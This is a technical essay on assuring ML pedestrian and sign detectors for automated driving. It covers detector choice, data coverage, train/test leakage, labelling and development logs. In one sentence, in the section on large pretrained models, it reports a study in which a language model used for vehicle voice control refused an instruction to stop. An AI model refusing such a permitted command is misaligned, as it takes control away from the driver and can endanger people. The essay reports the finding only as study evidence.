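Recalibration may also fail in conditions that differ from those in which engineers performed it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on images with added fog, in which recalibration improved the confidence scores but the bounding boxes still became less accurate. The paper also notes that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

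### What engineers can inspect or prove

Pavlitska and colleagues are concerned that poor explainability hides failure modes and so weakens the safety validation, though they do not regard it as directly hazardous. A two-stage detector's proposals help by showing where a miss occurred. A transformer detector's attention maps show which parts of the image the network drew on, but a strong weight on a pedestrian's legs does not prove that the legs caused the detection. None of the three detector types shows why it rejected a region.

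Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof, usually of local robustness, which means that changing any pixels in a given image by less than a set limit cannot alter the output. Paterson and colleagues report that these methods need a lot of computation and do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications. YOLOv5s is in principle easier to verify than a network that uses attention, because its hidden layers use a function made of two straight lines, while attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image. But YOLOv5s has 191 layers, so a useful proof is still unlikely. Even a successful proof would cover only tiny changes to the images tested, which excludes changes as large as heavy rain. For now, formal verifiability is a reason to keep the checks around the detector simple, but hardly a reason to prefer one detector over another.

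### Measuring distance: one camera, several cameras or several sensors

A single-camera detector outputs boxes in pixels, and other software has to convert them to distances. If it uses the height of the box, a small error in that height can cause a large error in distance. The pedestrian in the earlier example was 21 pixels tall at 80 m, so a box one pixel too short would give a distance of 84 m, an error eight times SMIRK's limit of 50 cm. Assuming the wrong height for the pedestrian can cause an even larger error. Software that assumes a height of 1.7 m would place a 1.2 m child standing 40 m away at 57 m. Estimating distance from where the feet touch the ground avoids assuming a height, but requires a clear view of the feet and an accurate model of the road's slope.

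Multi-camera bird's-eye-view models place the features from all the cameras on one top-down map of the car's surroundings. A pedestrian who walks out of one camera's view into another's stays on the same map. Some models estimate a depth for each part of the image and project its features onto the map. Others start from each square of the map and use attention to collect features from the matching places in the images. The detector outputs boxes in metres, so testers can score it directly against a position requirement.

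The drawback is that the distances are still estimates unless two cameras see the same object from different angles. The model also depends on exact data about where each camera points, so a knocked camera can shift the estimated position of every object in its view. Training usually requires three-dimensional labels, which are more expensive than boxes drawn on images. Confidence scores need separate calibration. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested calibration methods on three-dimensional detectors with the nuScenes dataset and found that two methods designed for flat images did not work well on these detectors.

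Fused-sensor models add lidar or radar. Both measure distance directly and work in the dark, so they help with limits that more camera images cannot fix. The extra sensors add cost, and the software has to align measurements taken at slightly different times and from different positions.

How a system combines its sensors matters as much as which sensors it has. SMIRK checks the camera image only after the radar has detected something, so it misses a pedestrian if either sensor does. In a hypothetical example where the radar misses 2% of pedestrians, the camera misses 7%, and the misses are independent, SMIRK would miss 1 − 0.98 × 0.93, or 8.9%. A system that reacts to either sensor would miss only 0.02 × 0.07, or 0.14%, but would also brake for either sensor's false detections. Real misses are not independent, since a pedestrian partly behind a parked van can be hard for both sensors to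 detect.

A neural network that fuses raw features from both sensors can use evidence too weak for detection by either sensor alone, such as a faint echo that coincides with a blurred shape. But a single network failure can then lose a pedestrian in both channels, so the team can no longer count the sensors as two independent chances of detection in its safety case. A team considering learned fusion should at least test it with each sensor switched off in turn.

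### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Some recent detectors start from a large model trained on huge collections of images or text. One approach keeps the pretrained model's internal features and trains a detector on top of them. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its D-ECE was 8.5% on BDD100K and 8.7% on Cityscapes, another driving dataset, better than the Faster R-CNN it was compared with. However, running such a large network on every frame takes a lot of computation, and these D-ECE results do not show whether it could run within a car's time limit.

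The other approach is to ask a general vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to list the objects in an image and their coordinates. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models from Google, OpenAI and others without extra training, and compared them with YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4. The test set, PeSOTIF, contains 1,126 difficult driving frames showing rain, snow, glare, overturned trucks and similar hazards.

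The best vision-language model, Gemini 3, had recall more than 25% higher than YOLOv5's and also beat RT-DETRv4 on mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. When mAP included stricter IoU thresholds, RT-DETRv4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 (0.420 against 0.407). On images with artificially added disturbances, the specialised detectors did best, with YOLOv5 leading on mAP at 0.5 and RT-DETRv4 on recall. Broad training therefore seems to help a model recognise unusual objects in natural bad weather, but specialised detectors still draw bounding boxes that fit more tightly.

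Zhou and colleagues shrank each image to fit within 800 by 600 pixels, which may have worsened the general models' results on distant objects. A pedestrian 21 pixels tall in a full HD frame would shrink to about nine pixels. Zhou and colleagues suggest using these models to check a conventional detector rather than replace it.

A check on a detector helps only if it runs when the detector fails. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a driving system in which a small YOLO detector decides when to call a large vision-language model. With the smallest version of YOLOv8, the detector missed a distant pedestrian, so the large model never examined the scene. The next size up found 1,744 objects instead of 1,388 in one episode and called the large model on 66% of frames instead of 55%, without taking longer. A larger detector reduces this problem, but a miss can still prevent the large model from being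 called.

Assurance is harder too, because the carmaker controls neither the training data nor the training. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a paper from York and Jaguar Land Rover, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that the carmaker therefore cannot use the usual method, which traces a model's history from data collection to testing. They tested four language models on turning 30 spoken commands into vehicle controls. Some responses took less than 0.1 seconds and others many seconds; at 20 m/s, a car travels 40 m in two seconds. One model refused an instruction to stop. The refusal may have no counterpart in a pedestrian detector, because the task was voice control, but the delays and the missing training history are relevant to detection as well.

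### Separate perception or one end-to-end model

The options so far all produce a description of the scene, which other software uses to drive. An end-to-end model is instead a single network trained for the whole task, from sensor data to a driving decision or planned path. SparseDrive, whose training loss Liao and colleagues changed, is a compromise because it still outputs the objects it detects.

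Supporters of end-to-end models argue that a list of boxes throws away useful information. If the list has no field for the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, the planning software can't use it, even if the camera shows it clearly. Training the whole system on the quality of its driving also avoids a problem with setting separate requirements for the detector, which can improve its mAP without making the car any safer.

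The first argument against a network that outputs only a path is that it is hard to test. York's SR1 sets a detection rate, which can't be measured for such a network because it doesn't output detections. Developers can compare its path with a human driver's, but a scene usually has several safe paths, so a difference is not necessarily an error.

Japan raised the issue at the United Nations in October 2026, in a paper for the working group on automated driving systems. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle-regulation documents, the paper recognises two benefits: more flexible responses to traffic, and lower deployment costs because the car depends less on high-definition maps. It also raises concerns about limited visibility into decisions, reproducibility, and finding the root cause of an accident.

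The concern about visibility also applies partly to separate perception models, since nobody can read the reasons for a missed pedestrian from YOLO's weights. Engineers can, however, inspect the object list that a separate perception model passes to the planner. An end-to-end model can have an extra output that displays detected objects, but this is reassuring only if the driving decision depends on that output. Otherwise, the network could mark a pedestrian correctly on the display and still plan a path that would hit them.

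Engineers have trouble repeating a drive with either design, because a slight change in steering alters the next camera image, and the differences grow. If they instead replay recorded images through a model with fixed weights, either kind should give nearly the same output each time. Engineers can then compare a separate detector's output with the pedestrians' true positions, but they have no such reference for an end-to-end model's path.

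The root-cause argument is the strongest of the three. If a vehicle with a separate perception system hits a pedestrian, investigators can check whether she was in the object database. If she wasn't, they examine the sensors, the detector and the tracking software. If she was, they examine the planning. This check indicates which part to fix and what data to collect, although it does not explain why the detector missed her. With a single network, the only remedy may be to retrain the whole system, which could change its behaviour in any other situation.

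An end-to-end car that crashed less often would be safer even if nobody understood its failures. But serious crashes are so rare that a team needs an enormous amount of driving to demonstrate a low rate. Before release, the team has to rely on other evidence, which is much easier to produce when perception is a separate component.

In its paper, Japan asks the group to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments. It does not propose a ban. The proposed mandate for the group's next phase requires the group's rules to be "performance based and technology neutral", which may make it hard to single out one design. A neutral rule could instead require any manufacturer to show how it would find the cause of a crash. The mandate sets a deadline of January 2029 for draft proposals.

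### How York and SMIRK justified YOLO

York justifies its choice of model by precedent. Hawkins writes that YOLO "has been successfully used for perception in autonomous driving applications", and Paterson and colleagues choose it because others have demonstrated it in a similar context. The team would also start from a network already used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the truck and its own vehicle encounter similar scenes.

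Precedent is a sensible reason to try YOLO first, because other users have found many of its problems, and tools and expertise are easy to get. But precedent is weak evidence that YOLO can meet York's requirements. The argument from precedent includes no miss rate for the earlier uses, and "YOLO" covers many versions with different accuracy. The argument also leaves "similar" undefined, which matters because a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's and captures signs from a different angle. It covers only successes, so a reader can't tell how many projects tried YOLO and gave it up.

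Hawkins notes that detectors such as YOLO are known to generalise poorly in open-world settings such as driving. His remedies are mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and a schedule that varies the training step size. Both can improve a model, but York gives no result showing that they solve this problem here.

SMIRK's team read the speed tests that Ultralytics, the supplier of YOLOv5, publishes for different sizes of the model, and judged that the small version, YOLOv5s, offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. The team then checked that this version was feasible in its own set-up, which provided evidence about SMIRK itself that York's precedent cannot.

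The comparison covered only one family of detectors, however, and the figures came from the supplier. It is also unclear whether SMIRK needed such a small model. It must process ten frames a second, which allows 100 ms per frame. In the *Le-DETR* comparison, even the largest YOLOv5 took under 9 ms, though SMIRK's hardware may be slower and also has to run other tasks. The gain from a larger model might have been modest, since the largest was only 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the smallest in the traffic benchmark. The published reasoning doesn't show whether that gain would have included better detection of distant pedestrians.

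The class of model must be chosen carefully even though the model will be tested later. Later tests will expose some bad choices, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to include. By the time they do, the carmaker may have settled on the cameras and the processor, and a team that has worked on one class for a year has a strong incentive to adjust the model instead of replacing it.

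### A stronger comparison for a pedestrian detector

A better justification would compare several classes of model on the same task. The draft below illustrates this with SMIRK's numerical limits and assumes that SMIRK's developers have extended its ODD to rain and night. Candidates could include YOLOv5s, a larger one-stage detector, a two-stage detector, a real-time transformer and a model that fuses camera and radar.

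| Criterion | Measurement for every candidate | Decision rule | Published evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Misses within 50 m, per frame and per encounter | At most 7% of frames; encounter limit from the risk analysis | YOLO and RT-DETR change places between benchmarks |
| False detections | False positives per image at the threshold the car will use | At most 0.1% | Depends heavily on the threshold |
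| Position | Error in metres, up to 80 m | At most 50 cm | One camera is unlikely to be enough |
| Timing | Slowest frames on the car's own processor, including crowded scenes | Under 100 ms | Ample margin on graphics chips; the spread varies |
| Robustness | All error rates again, in rain and at night separately | Same limits in each condition | Rain and night are harder for pedestrians than fog or snow |
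| Calibration | D-ECE in each condition, after temperature scaling | Set a limit if later software uses the score as a probability | Often breaks down in conditions unlike the training data |
| Interpretability | Share of misses that engineers can trace to a particular step | Tie-breaker | Two-stage detectors have an advantage |
| Formal verification | Properties that a tool has actually proved | Credit for completed proofs only | Little at industrial scale |
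| Hardware fit | Change in error rates after conversion to the car's chip | All limits still hold | Ordinary processors favour YOLO |

For a fair comparison, each class of model needs the same development data and a similar amount of tuning. The team should also train each candidate several times, because results can vary more between runs of the same design than between designs.

The team should first reject any class that fails a limit, then choose among the rest by their margin on missed pedestrians. It should not combine the criteria into one weighted score, because a detector's high speed could then offset more missed pedestrians. If every class fails the same limit, the team has to change the requirement, the sensors or the ODD, and finding this out before training the final model saves a lot of work.

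## Collecting the data and splitting it for training and testing

A safety case needs requirements on the data as well as on the model. Both worked examples group their data requirements under four properties. Data are relevant if they match the roads, camera and vehicle that the model will be used with. They are complete if they cover the conditions in the robustness requirement, such as each level of rain and fog. They are balanced if every class of object, including the rare ones, has enough examples. They are accurate if the labels and bounding boxes are correct.

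York starts with about 52,000 camera images of traffic signs on German roads. The signs fall into 43 classes, and people labelled the images mostly by hand. The car, however, will drive in the UK with a different camera. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes a check for each.

| Requirement | York's check | Does it persuade? |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | The cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution | Partly; it omits where the camera sits on the car |
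| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Staff find and remove the others | Yes, but the scenes are still German |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Trained labellers and random checks | Sound method, but no error rate |
| DR4: equal numbers of every UK sign | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs | Only for signs that Germany also has |
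| DR5: every viable combination of conditions | Count the conditions and add synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce | No |

Hawkins explains in a note that DR1 includes the camera's mounting position, but the check compares only performance and resolution. A short recording from the target car would show whether the mounting position also meets DR1.

Removing foreign signs is a good check because anyone can repeat it. But German traffic keeps to the right, so most signs in the images stand on the right of the road, while most UK signs stand on the left. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but also reverse the lettering on every stop sign, so York needs some images from UK roads.

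Merging the wildlife warnings is reasonable if the car responds to all of them in the same way, though York should then rewrite DR4 to permit it. Equal class sizes can also mislead, because many images may show the same sign. Splitting 52,000 images equally among 43 classes gives about 1,200 images of stop signs, but if each approach to a sign produced 40 frames, they would show only 30 different signs. York doesn't report the number of different signs, which matters more than the number of images.

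Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK. They replaced the word "sufficient" in the completeness requirements they borrowed because it was too vague. York's DR1 still requires images to be "sufficiently representative". The SMIRK team's software automatically checks that every image has the camera's dimensions, that every box lies inside its image, and that pedestrians appear at a wide enough range of distances and positions. It also compares the colours of new images with a reference, which would reveal a batch of night scenes. A dataset can fail these checks, and the team can rerun them whenever it adds data.

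### More combinations than images

York's robustness requirement covers 1,728 combinations of six conditions. Paterson and colleagues define completeness across all classes, so with 43 classes the total is 74,304 combinations. York's 52,000 images could not cover them all, even if each image showed a different one. The stop sign, for example, has about 1,200 images for its 1,728 combinations. Leaving out impossible combinations would reduce the total, but York does not list any.

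York's check finds too few images with heavy rain, but it counts one condition at a time. A dataset could contain thousands of images taken in heavy rain and thousands taken in darkness, but none taken in both.

The total also depends on how finely engineers divide each condition. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) count 16,856 combinations for another system with 43 sign classes, using seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration. They accept that most practical systems cannot achieve complete coverage, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why these don't undermine the system's safety. York would have at least 22,000 gaps, too many to explain one by one, so it needs a rule for deciding which to fill.

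One such rule is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different conditions to appear together at least once. York's six conditions contain 183 pairs, and about 20 well-chosen images can cover them all. If sign class counts as a seventh condition, the minimum rises to 172 images, because each of the 43 classes must appear with each of the four levels of rain.

Pairwise coverage needs fewer images, but it can miss combinations of three or more conditions. York's own example of a hard case is an obscured sign in fog and low light. Pairwise coverage guarantees an image of each pair of these conditions, but not one with all three. The six conditions have 847 three-way combinations, and 20 images can show at most 400 of them. Pairwise coverage also doesn't determine how many images each pair needs. In ordinary software, one run often reveals whether a pair of settings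 triggers a bug. But a detector that finds one sign in fog may still miss the next, so each pair needs enough images to estimate a miss rate.

Borg and colleagues used pairwise coverage to choose test scenarios for SMIRK's complete braking system. They reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios and report that these cover every pair of parameter values. Full coverage would take at least 30 scenarios, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs and each scenario can contain only one of them. In the published list, for example, the woman in casual clothes never walks straight towards the car. An assessor can catch this kind of mistake by multiplying the numbers of options for two parameters and comparing the result with the number of scenarios.

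Risk-based sampling collects more images of conditions where a miss is most likely or would do most harm. A team might collect hundreds of images of half-hidden stop signs in fog and very few of undamaged signs in light rain. This can cover dangerous three-way combinations that pairwise selection would include only by chance. But it relies on experts to know in advance what is dangerous, so a hazard nobody thought of gets no extra images. The two methods work well together, with pairwise coverage as a minimum for every condition and extra images for those the risk analysis identifies as high-risk.

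### Three sets of data

York sets aside 20% of the images in each class as internal test data, or about 10,400 of the original 52,000. The rest are development data. People outside the development team create a third set, the verification data.

The team needs separate development, internal test and verification data because the first two influence the final model. Training fits the weights to the development data, and choosing the candidate with the best internal test score makes the choice depend on the internal test data. Only the verification data have had no influence on the model, provided that nobody reuses them after a failed attempt.

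Developers should not know what the verification data contain. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a team can always add an image the model got wrong to the training set and find a new model that gets it right. That new model may still fail on similar images. For example, if developers learn that the verification data include a stop sign behind a particular kind of hedge, they can fix that case without fixing the general weakness.

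Verification data must still be relevant and accurate, but Paterson and colleagues do not require them to be balanced or complete. They should contain a higher share of hard cases than ordinary driving, where such cases are rare. Suppose one image in 200 shows dense fog, one in 50 shows a half-hidden sign, and the two are independent. A random set of 10,000 images would then contain about one with both, too few to measure a miss rate. York therefore adds images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems.

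When a test set over-represents rare conditions such as fog, its overall score differs from the rate to expect on the road. If a detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 90% in fog, it scores 94.5% on a set where half the signs are in fog. On roads where 2% of signs appear in fog, it would find 98.8%. The team should report a score for each condition, and weight those scores by how often each condition occurs on the road to estimate performance there.

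### Leakage

A test on held-back images shows how well a detector performs on new scenes only if those scenes were not used during development. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during development, for example through near-copies of test images in the training set.

Driving data most often leaks between the development and test sets through neighbouring frames. At 20 m/s and ten frames a second, a car moves only 2 m from one frame to the next. If a team holds back 20% of frames at random, about 4% of test frames (0.2 × 0.2) will have both neighbours in the test set, and the other 96% will have at least one in the development data. Hawkins describes York's 20% as a share of the images in each class and does not mention keeping frames from one approach to a sign together. If York chose its test images individually, its internal test partly measures how well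 the detector recognises particular signs from the development data.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of data leakage on object detection. They trained YOLOv7 on five driving sequences from a Volvo Cars dataset and tested it on two others. They then copied a growing share of the 1,790 test images into the training set, removing one training image for each image added, and averaged the results over ten random repeats.

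| Test images copied into training | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.628 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.800 |

The first step replaced only 179 images, about 4% of the training set. If the detector had improved only on those images, mAP would have risen roughly a third as much. Most of the gain therefore probably came from other frames of the same two drives. A random split of video leaks in the same way, by putting frames from one drive in both the training and test sets. The team also found previously unknown leakage in KITTI, a popular driving benchmark.

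### Returning to the same streets

Keeping each drive in one set prevents leakage between neighbouring frames, but test cars often return to the same streets, so the training and test sets can still contain the same places. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 85.5% of test samples in nuScenes and 41.9% in Argoverse 2, both public datasets, lay within 5 m of a training sample. They then split both datasets by area, which cut these shares to 1.1% and zero, and retrained models that use sensor data to map nearby lane dividers, road edges and crossings. On nuScenes, the mean average precision (mAP) of the best camera-based model fell from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2, which covers more ground, the same model's mAP fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

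Another experiment suggests that the models had memorised the streets. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points with the original split, but by at most 0.7 with the new one. When Lilja and colleagues tested models on areas of nuScenes far from the training areas, the same model's average fell further, to 21.4.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, compared models on identical scenes, so that harder test areas could not explain a drop in score. They studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for end-to-end driving in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split by area, then scored both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a scale of 100, when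 trained on the split by area. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the models with sensors, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

Earlier in 2026, Löwens and colleagues had concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain driving performance. They removed Pittsburgh from one model's training data, and its score did not drop on a test that included artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh but tested two other models on recorded scenes, and those models' scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points there, so something other than memorised places caused part of the 11-point drop. It is still unclear whether memorised places also raise scores on re-rendered scenes.

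The evidence for object detection is weaker. Poh and colleagues report that SparseDrive's detection mAP on nuScenes fell from 0.418 to 0.328 when the data was split by area, but the two versions were tested on different scenes. Lilja and colleagues consider the original splits fair for vehicle detection because the same vehicle is unlikely to be in the same position on another day. Stop signs don't move, however, so York's detector could learn that a particular junction has one. In this respect, its task is closer to mapping than to pedestrian detection.

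Some datasets now come with a measure of how much their training and test locations overlap. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset from one compact district, assigns each survey route entirely to one set, yet 35.0% of its test route lies within 5 m of a training route. This overlap is acceptable for a shuttle that will only drive streets in its training data. For a car that must work on any UK road, the team should test on UK streets absent from the training data.

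### How SMIRK split its data

SMIRK's team generated all its images in the simulator. Each of eight human figures performs the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at different speeds, angles and distances. Five simple shapes serve as objects that should not trigger braking. The team gave each set its own figures and shapes:

| Set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
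| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The team split the development images into a training set and a tuning set, keeping all frames from each video sequence in the same set.

This split prevents the detector from scoring well by memorising a figure's clothes or outline, and the child figure is a demanding test of whether it can detect a kind of pedestrian it has never seen. But every figure follows the same paths, so the verification data don't test the detector on new movements. The split also undermines the team's evidence that the dataset is balanced. Borg and colleagues compared the whole dataset with Swedish accident statistics and found that children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians, while people under 20 make up 12% of pedestrian deaths. But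 the training data contain no children, because the team had only one child figure and used it for testing. A team building a real product should put different children in all three sets and check the balance of each.

### Finding and preventing leakage

Engineers can search for near-copies of images with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. Two images with almost identical codes probably show the same scene. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports overlap between training and evaluation images in all five general image datasets it checked, including about 1.4% of the test images in COCO. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers hashing and splitting data by area. A team needs both, because a hash is likely to miss the same junction seen from another lane at dusk.

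*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners at a carmaker. Machine-learning engineers saw leakage as a data-splitting problem, while design and verification engineers thought about whether the data were representative. The practitioners found leakage more often by noticing suspicious results than by using dedicated tools, and they relied mostly on experience to prevent it.

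A written requirement would be more dependable, but neither York's five data requirements nor SMIRK's 20 include one on keeping the sets separate. For York, the requirement could be that no drive or physical sign appears in more than one set. A rule based only on the distance between images would need a large minimum, because a stop sign is visible from 80 m and two images taken 60 m apart can show the same sign.

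### Label errors

Wrong labels teach the detector wrong answers and make its test score unreliable. SMIRK's requirements allow at most one false detection per 1,000 images. If human labellers overlooked one pedestrian in every 500 images, a perfect detector would find those pedestrians, but the test would count them as two false detections per 1,000 images and the detector would fail. If the detector overlooked the same pedestrians as the labellers, the test would not record those misses. Labels therefore need an error rate well below what the requirement allows for the detector.

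Labellers also need an exact rule for drawing boxes. Under DR3, the box around a half-hidden sign must include the hidden half. A box around only the visible half has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct box, which is the usual threshold. However, DR3 sets no maximum box size, so a box around the entire image would comply. SMIRK has a better rule, which requires the box to contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in each dimension than the smallest box that does. A box at that limit has an IoU of 1/1.21, or 0.83, with the smallest one.

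The effect that Hawkins and colleagues cite was measured in medicine, where a model for retinal images made 30% fewer errors when specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Road signs are usually easier to judge than retinas, so the gain for York could be much smaller. York could measure it by having two people label the same few thousand images independently, resolving the differences, and retraining the detector on the corrected labels. Its random checks would also be more useful if it reported how many boxes were checked and how many errors were found. Finding no errors in 300 boxes, for example, is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%.

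### Synthetic training images

York fills its shortage of heavy-rain images by altering existing ones. It uses generative AI to add rain and glare, and simple mathematical models to add fog. Staff inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images, which shows that they look plausible to people, but York reports no measurement of whether they help the detector in real rain. The *FogDrive* results show that a detector can learn from synthetic fog, but the test scenes were also synthetic, so the results do not show how much of that learning carries over to real fog.

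The team can measure whether synthetic images of heavy rain help by training the detector with and without them and testing both versions on real images of heavy rain. Real images are scarce, but a few hundred may be more useful in the test set than in the training set. If all the heavy-rain images in both sets are synthetic, the detector can score well by learning the image generator's quirks.

SMIRK runs only in the simulator that produced its data, which avoids a mismatch between training and use. Borg and colleagues still conclude that simulated data are especially limited as a source of negative examples, meaning objects that should not trigger braking. Spheres and cones are poor substitutes for the bins, bollards and advertising figures found on a real street.

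Synthetic images can also cause leakage. York creates some of its verification images by altering existing ones. If the development data contains an original and the verification data contains a copy with added fog, both show the same sign at the same junction. The team should therefore split the originals first and keep every altered copy in the same set as its original.

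## Training the model and selecting one version for release

Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights which images the developers trained it on, how many earlier versions failed or why the team kept this one. AMLAS therefore requires a development log, and Paterson and colleagues rely on it as evidence for every claim about how developers built the model.

### What belongs in the development log

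An outsider should be able to repeat the training from the log and understand the reason for each decision. The table compares the information this requires with the log that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

| Entry | What an outsider needs | SMIRK's log |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exact version of each set, with a list of its images | Split by human figure, then about 80% for training and 20% for tuning |
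| Code | Version of every library, plus the type of graphics chip | YOLOv5, unmodified |
| Starting weights | The file, its source and the data behind it | None; random weights |
| Loss | Formula and any weighting | YOLOv5 default |
| Settings | Epochs, batch size, learning rate, augmentation | 10 epochs, batches of 8, default optimiser |
| Random seeds | One for each random step | Missing |
| Rejected attempts | Every version, its scores and the reason for dropping it | Missing for the detector |
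| Threshold | Value, rule and data used | 0.448, for 0.1% false positives per image on 27,843 images |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. With batches of eight, the program adjusts the weights after every eight images, so it made roughly 139,000 adjustments over SMIRK's ten epochs. Recording a setting as "default" is useful only if the version number is recorded too, because suppliers change their defaults. SMIRK's code history is public, so an outsider can probably work out the version.

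A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, order the images and augment them, so one logged seed may not control every step. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data. All three runs therefore saw the data in the same order, and the published spread between runs is probably too small. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), which presents a driving model, gives a better record by listing the software libraries and sampling steps that used the seed and stating that all benchmark results come from one trained version. Even with every seed fixed, results drift slightly because some graphics-chip operations add numbers in a varying order, so the team should also archive the trained weights. This is easy for SMIRK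 because the file is only about 14 MB.

SMIRK's team documented its failed attempts at the anomaly detector, so anyone extending the system can avoid repeating them. The detector first took the whole image as input, which worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for a simple shape on the road, because the background dominated the image. The team then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected bounding box and kept the one that stretches the crop to a pedestrian's average proportions. The results were still unreliable for close objects, so the team switched the detector off within 10 m.

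Companies may be reluctant to keep such a full record because, as Ashmore and colleagues note, developers often treat training settings as confidential. Confidentiality justifies restricting who can read the log, but not leaving the settings out of it.

### Starting from a truck's weights

York starts with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck and continues training on its own sign images. This is transfer learning, which Ashmore and colleagues recommend mainly because training a complex model from scratch can take weeks on many graphics chips. Hawkins goes further, arguing that the truck's weights are so close to those the car needs that starting from them speeds up learning "without compromising the ML safety requirements".

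The claim about speed is plausible, but the claim about safety doesn't follow from it. Reused weights can shorten training by a week and still carry over a weakness, such as poor detection at night. York's evidence is that the truck and the car encounter similar scenes, but that similarity needs to be checked for each driving condition. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) describes two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, that have almost the same object classes, although BDD100K has far more varied conditions, including night, rain and snow. Comparing the class lists would not reveal that difference.

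Further training can also damage abilities that the original network had, and mAP on the new task may not show the damage. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measures how well detectors still cover objects outside the classes they were retrained on. Two versions of a YOLOX detector had the same mAP of 18.16 on the new task. The version kept close to its original weights during training scored 61.13 points for coverage of the other objects, while the version made by blending the weights from before and after training scored 72.50.

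York could test its argument by training several versions from the truck's weights and several from random weights on the same data, then comparing their misses in each condition. York also needs a list of the truck's training images. If any of those images are also in York's internal test or verification data, starting from the truck's weights causes leakage, however carefully York split its own images. SMIRK's team avoided these problems by starting from random weights, which was practical because the simulator supplied over 100,000 labelled training images of a very simple world.

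### Weighting vulnerable road users in the loss

SMIRK uses YOLOv5's default loss, binary cross-entropy. If the detector assigns probability p to a pedestrian who is there, the loss is −ln p, and if nobody is there it is −ln(1 − p). A pedestrian given p = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and so does an empty patch of road given p = 0.9. The default therefore penalizes a confident miss and a confident false alarm equally, although SMIRK's hazard analysis rated the miss as more severe.

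Developers can change the balance by multiplying the loss for each object by a weight. Suppose children are 2% of the pedestrians in the training data and each child adds as much loss as each adult. A weight of 10 on children raises their share of the loss from 2% to 20/118, or 17%. Training will then improve results on children even where this makes results on adults slightly worse. If the data show only a few different children, the network may memorise them. No weight would help SMIRK, because its training data contain no children.

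Weighting can also be based on pose or occlusion, not just age. According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), pedestrian detectors miss people standing with their legs together significantly more often than people with their legs apart, and perform worst when something hides the lower body. Both conditions are common near crossings, where people stand waiting and parked cars hide their legs.

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) weights each pedestrian by an estimate of how critical a miss would be. Two kinds of detector trained this way on nuScenes missed fewer of the critical pedestrians without getting worse on the rest. Weighting by pose or age instead emphasizes the pedestrians who are missed most often, so a team may want to combine the two approaches. Weighting whole frames is harder to get right. *Hidden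 Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) discusses the difficulties and settles on a simple rule that gives more weight to frames where the correct driving output changes.

Any change to the weights in the loss also shifts the confidence scores, so the team has to set the threshold again afterwards.

### What augmentation can and cannot add

Augmentation alters training images to create more variety. It can train a detector to recognise a stop sign even when the image is darker, smaller or blurred. York's mix-up blends two images, so a sign may appear half-transparent over a different street. The result is unrealistic, but training on such images makes the network less likely to rely too much on any single detail.

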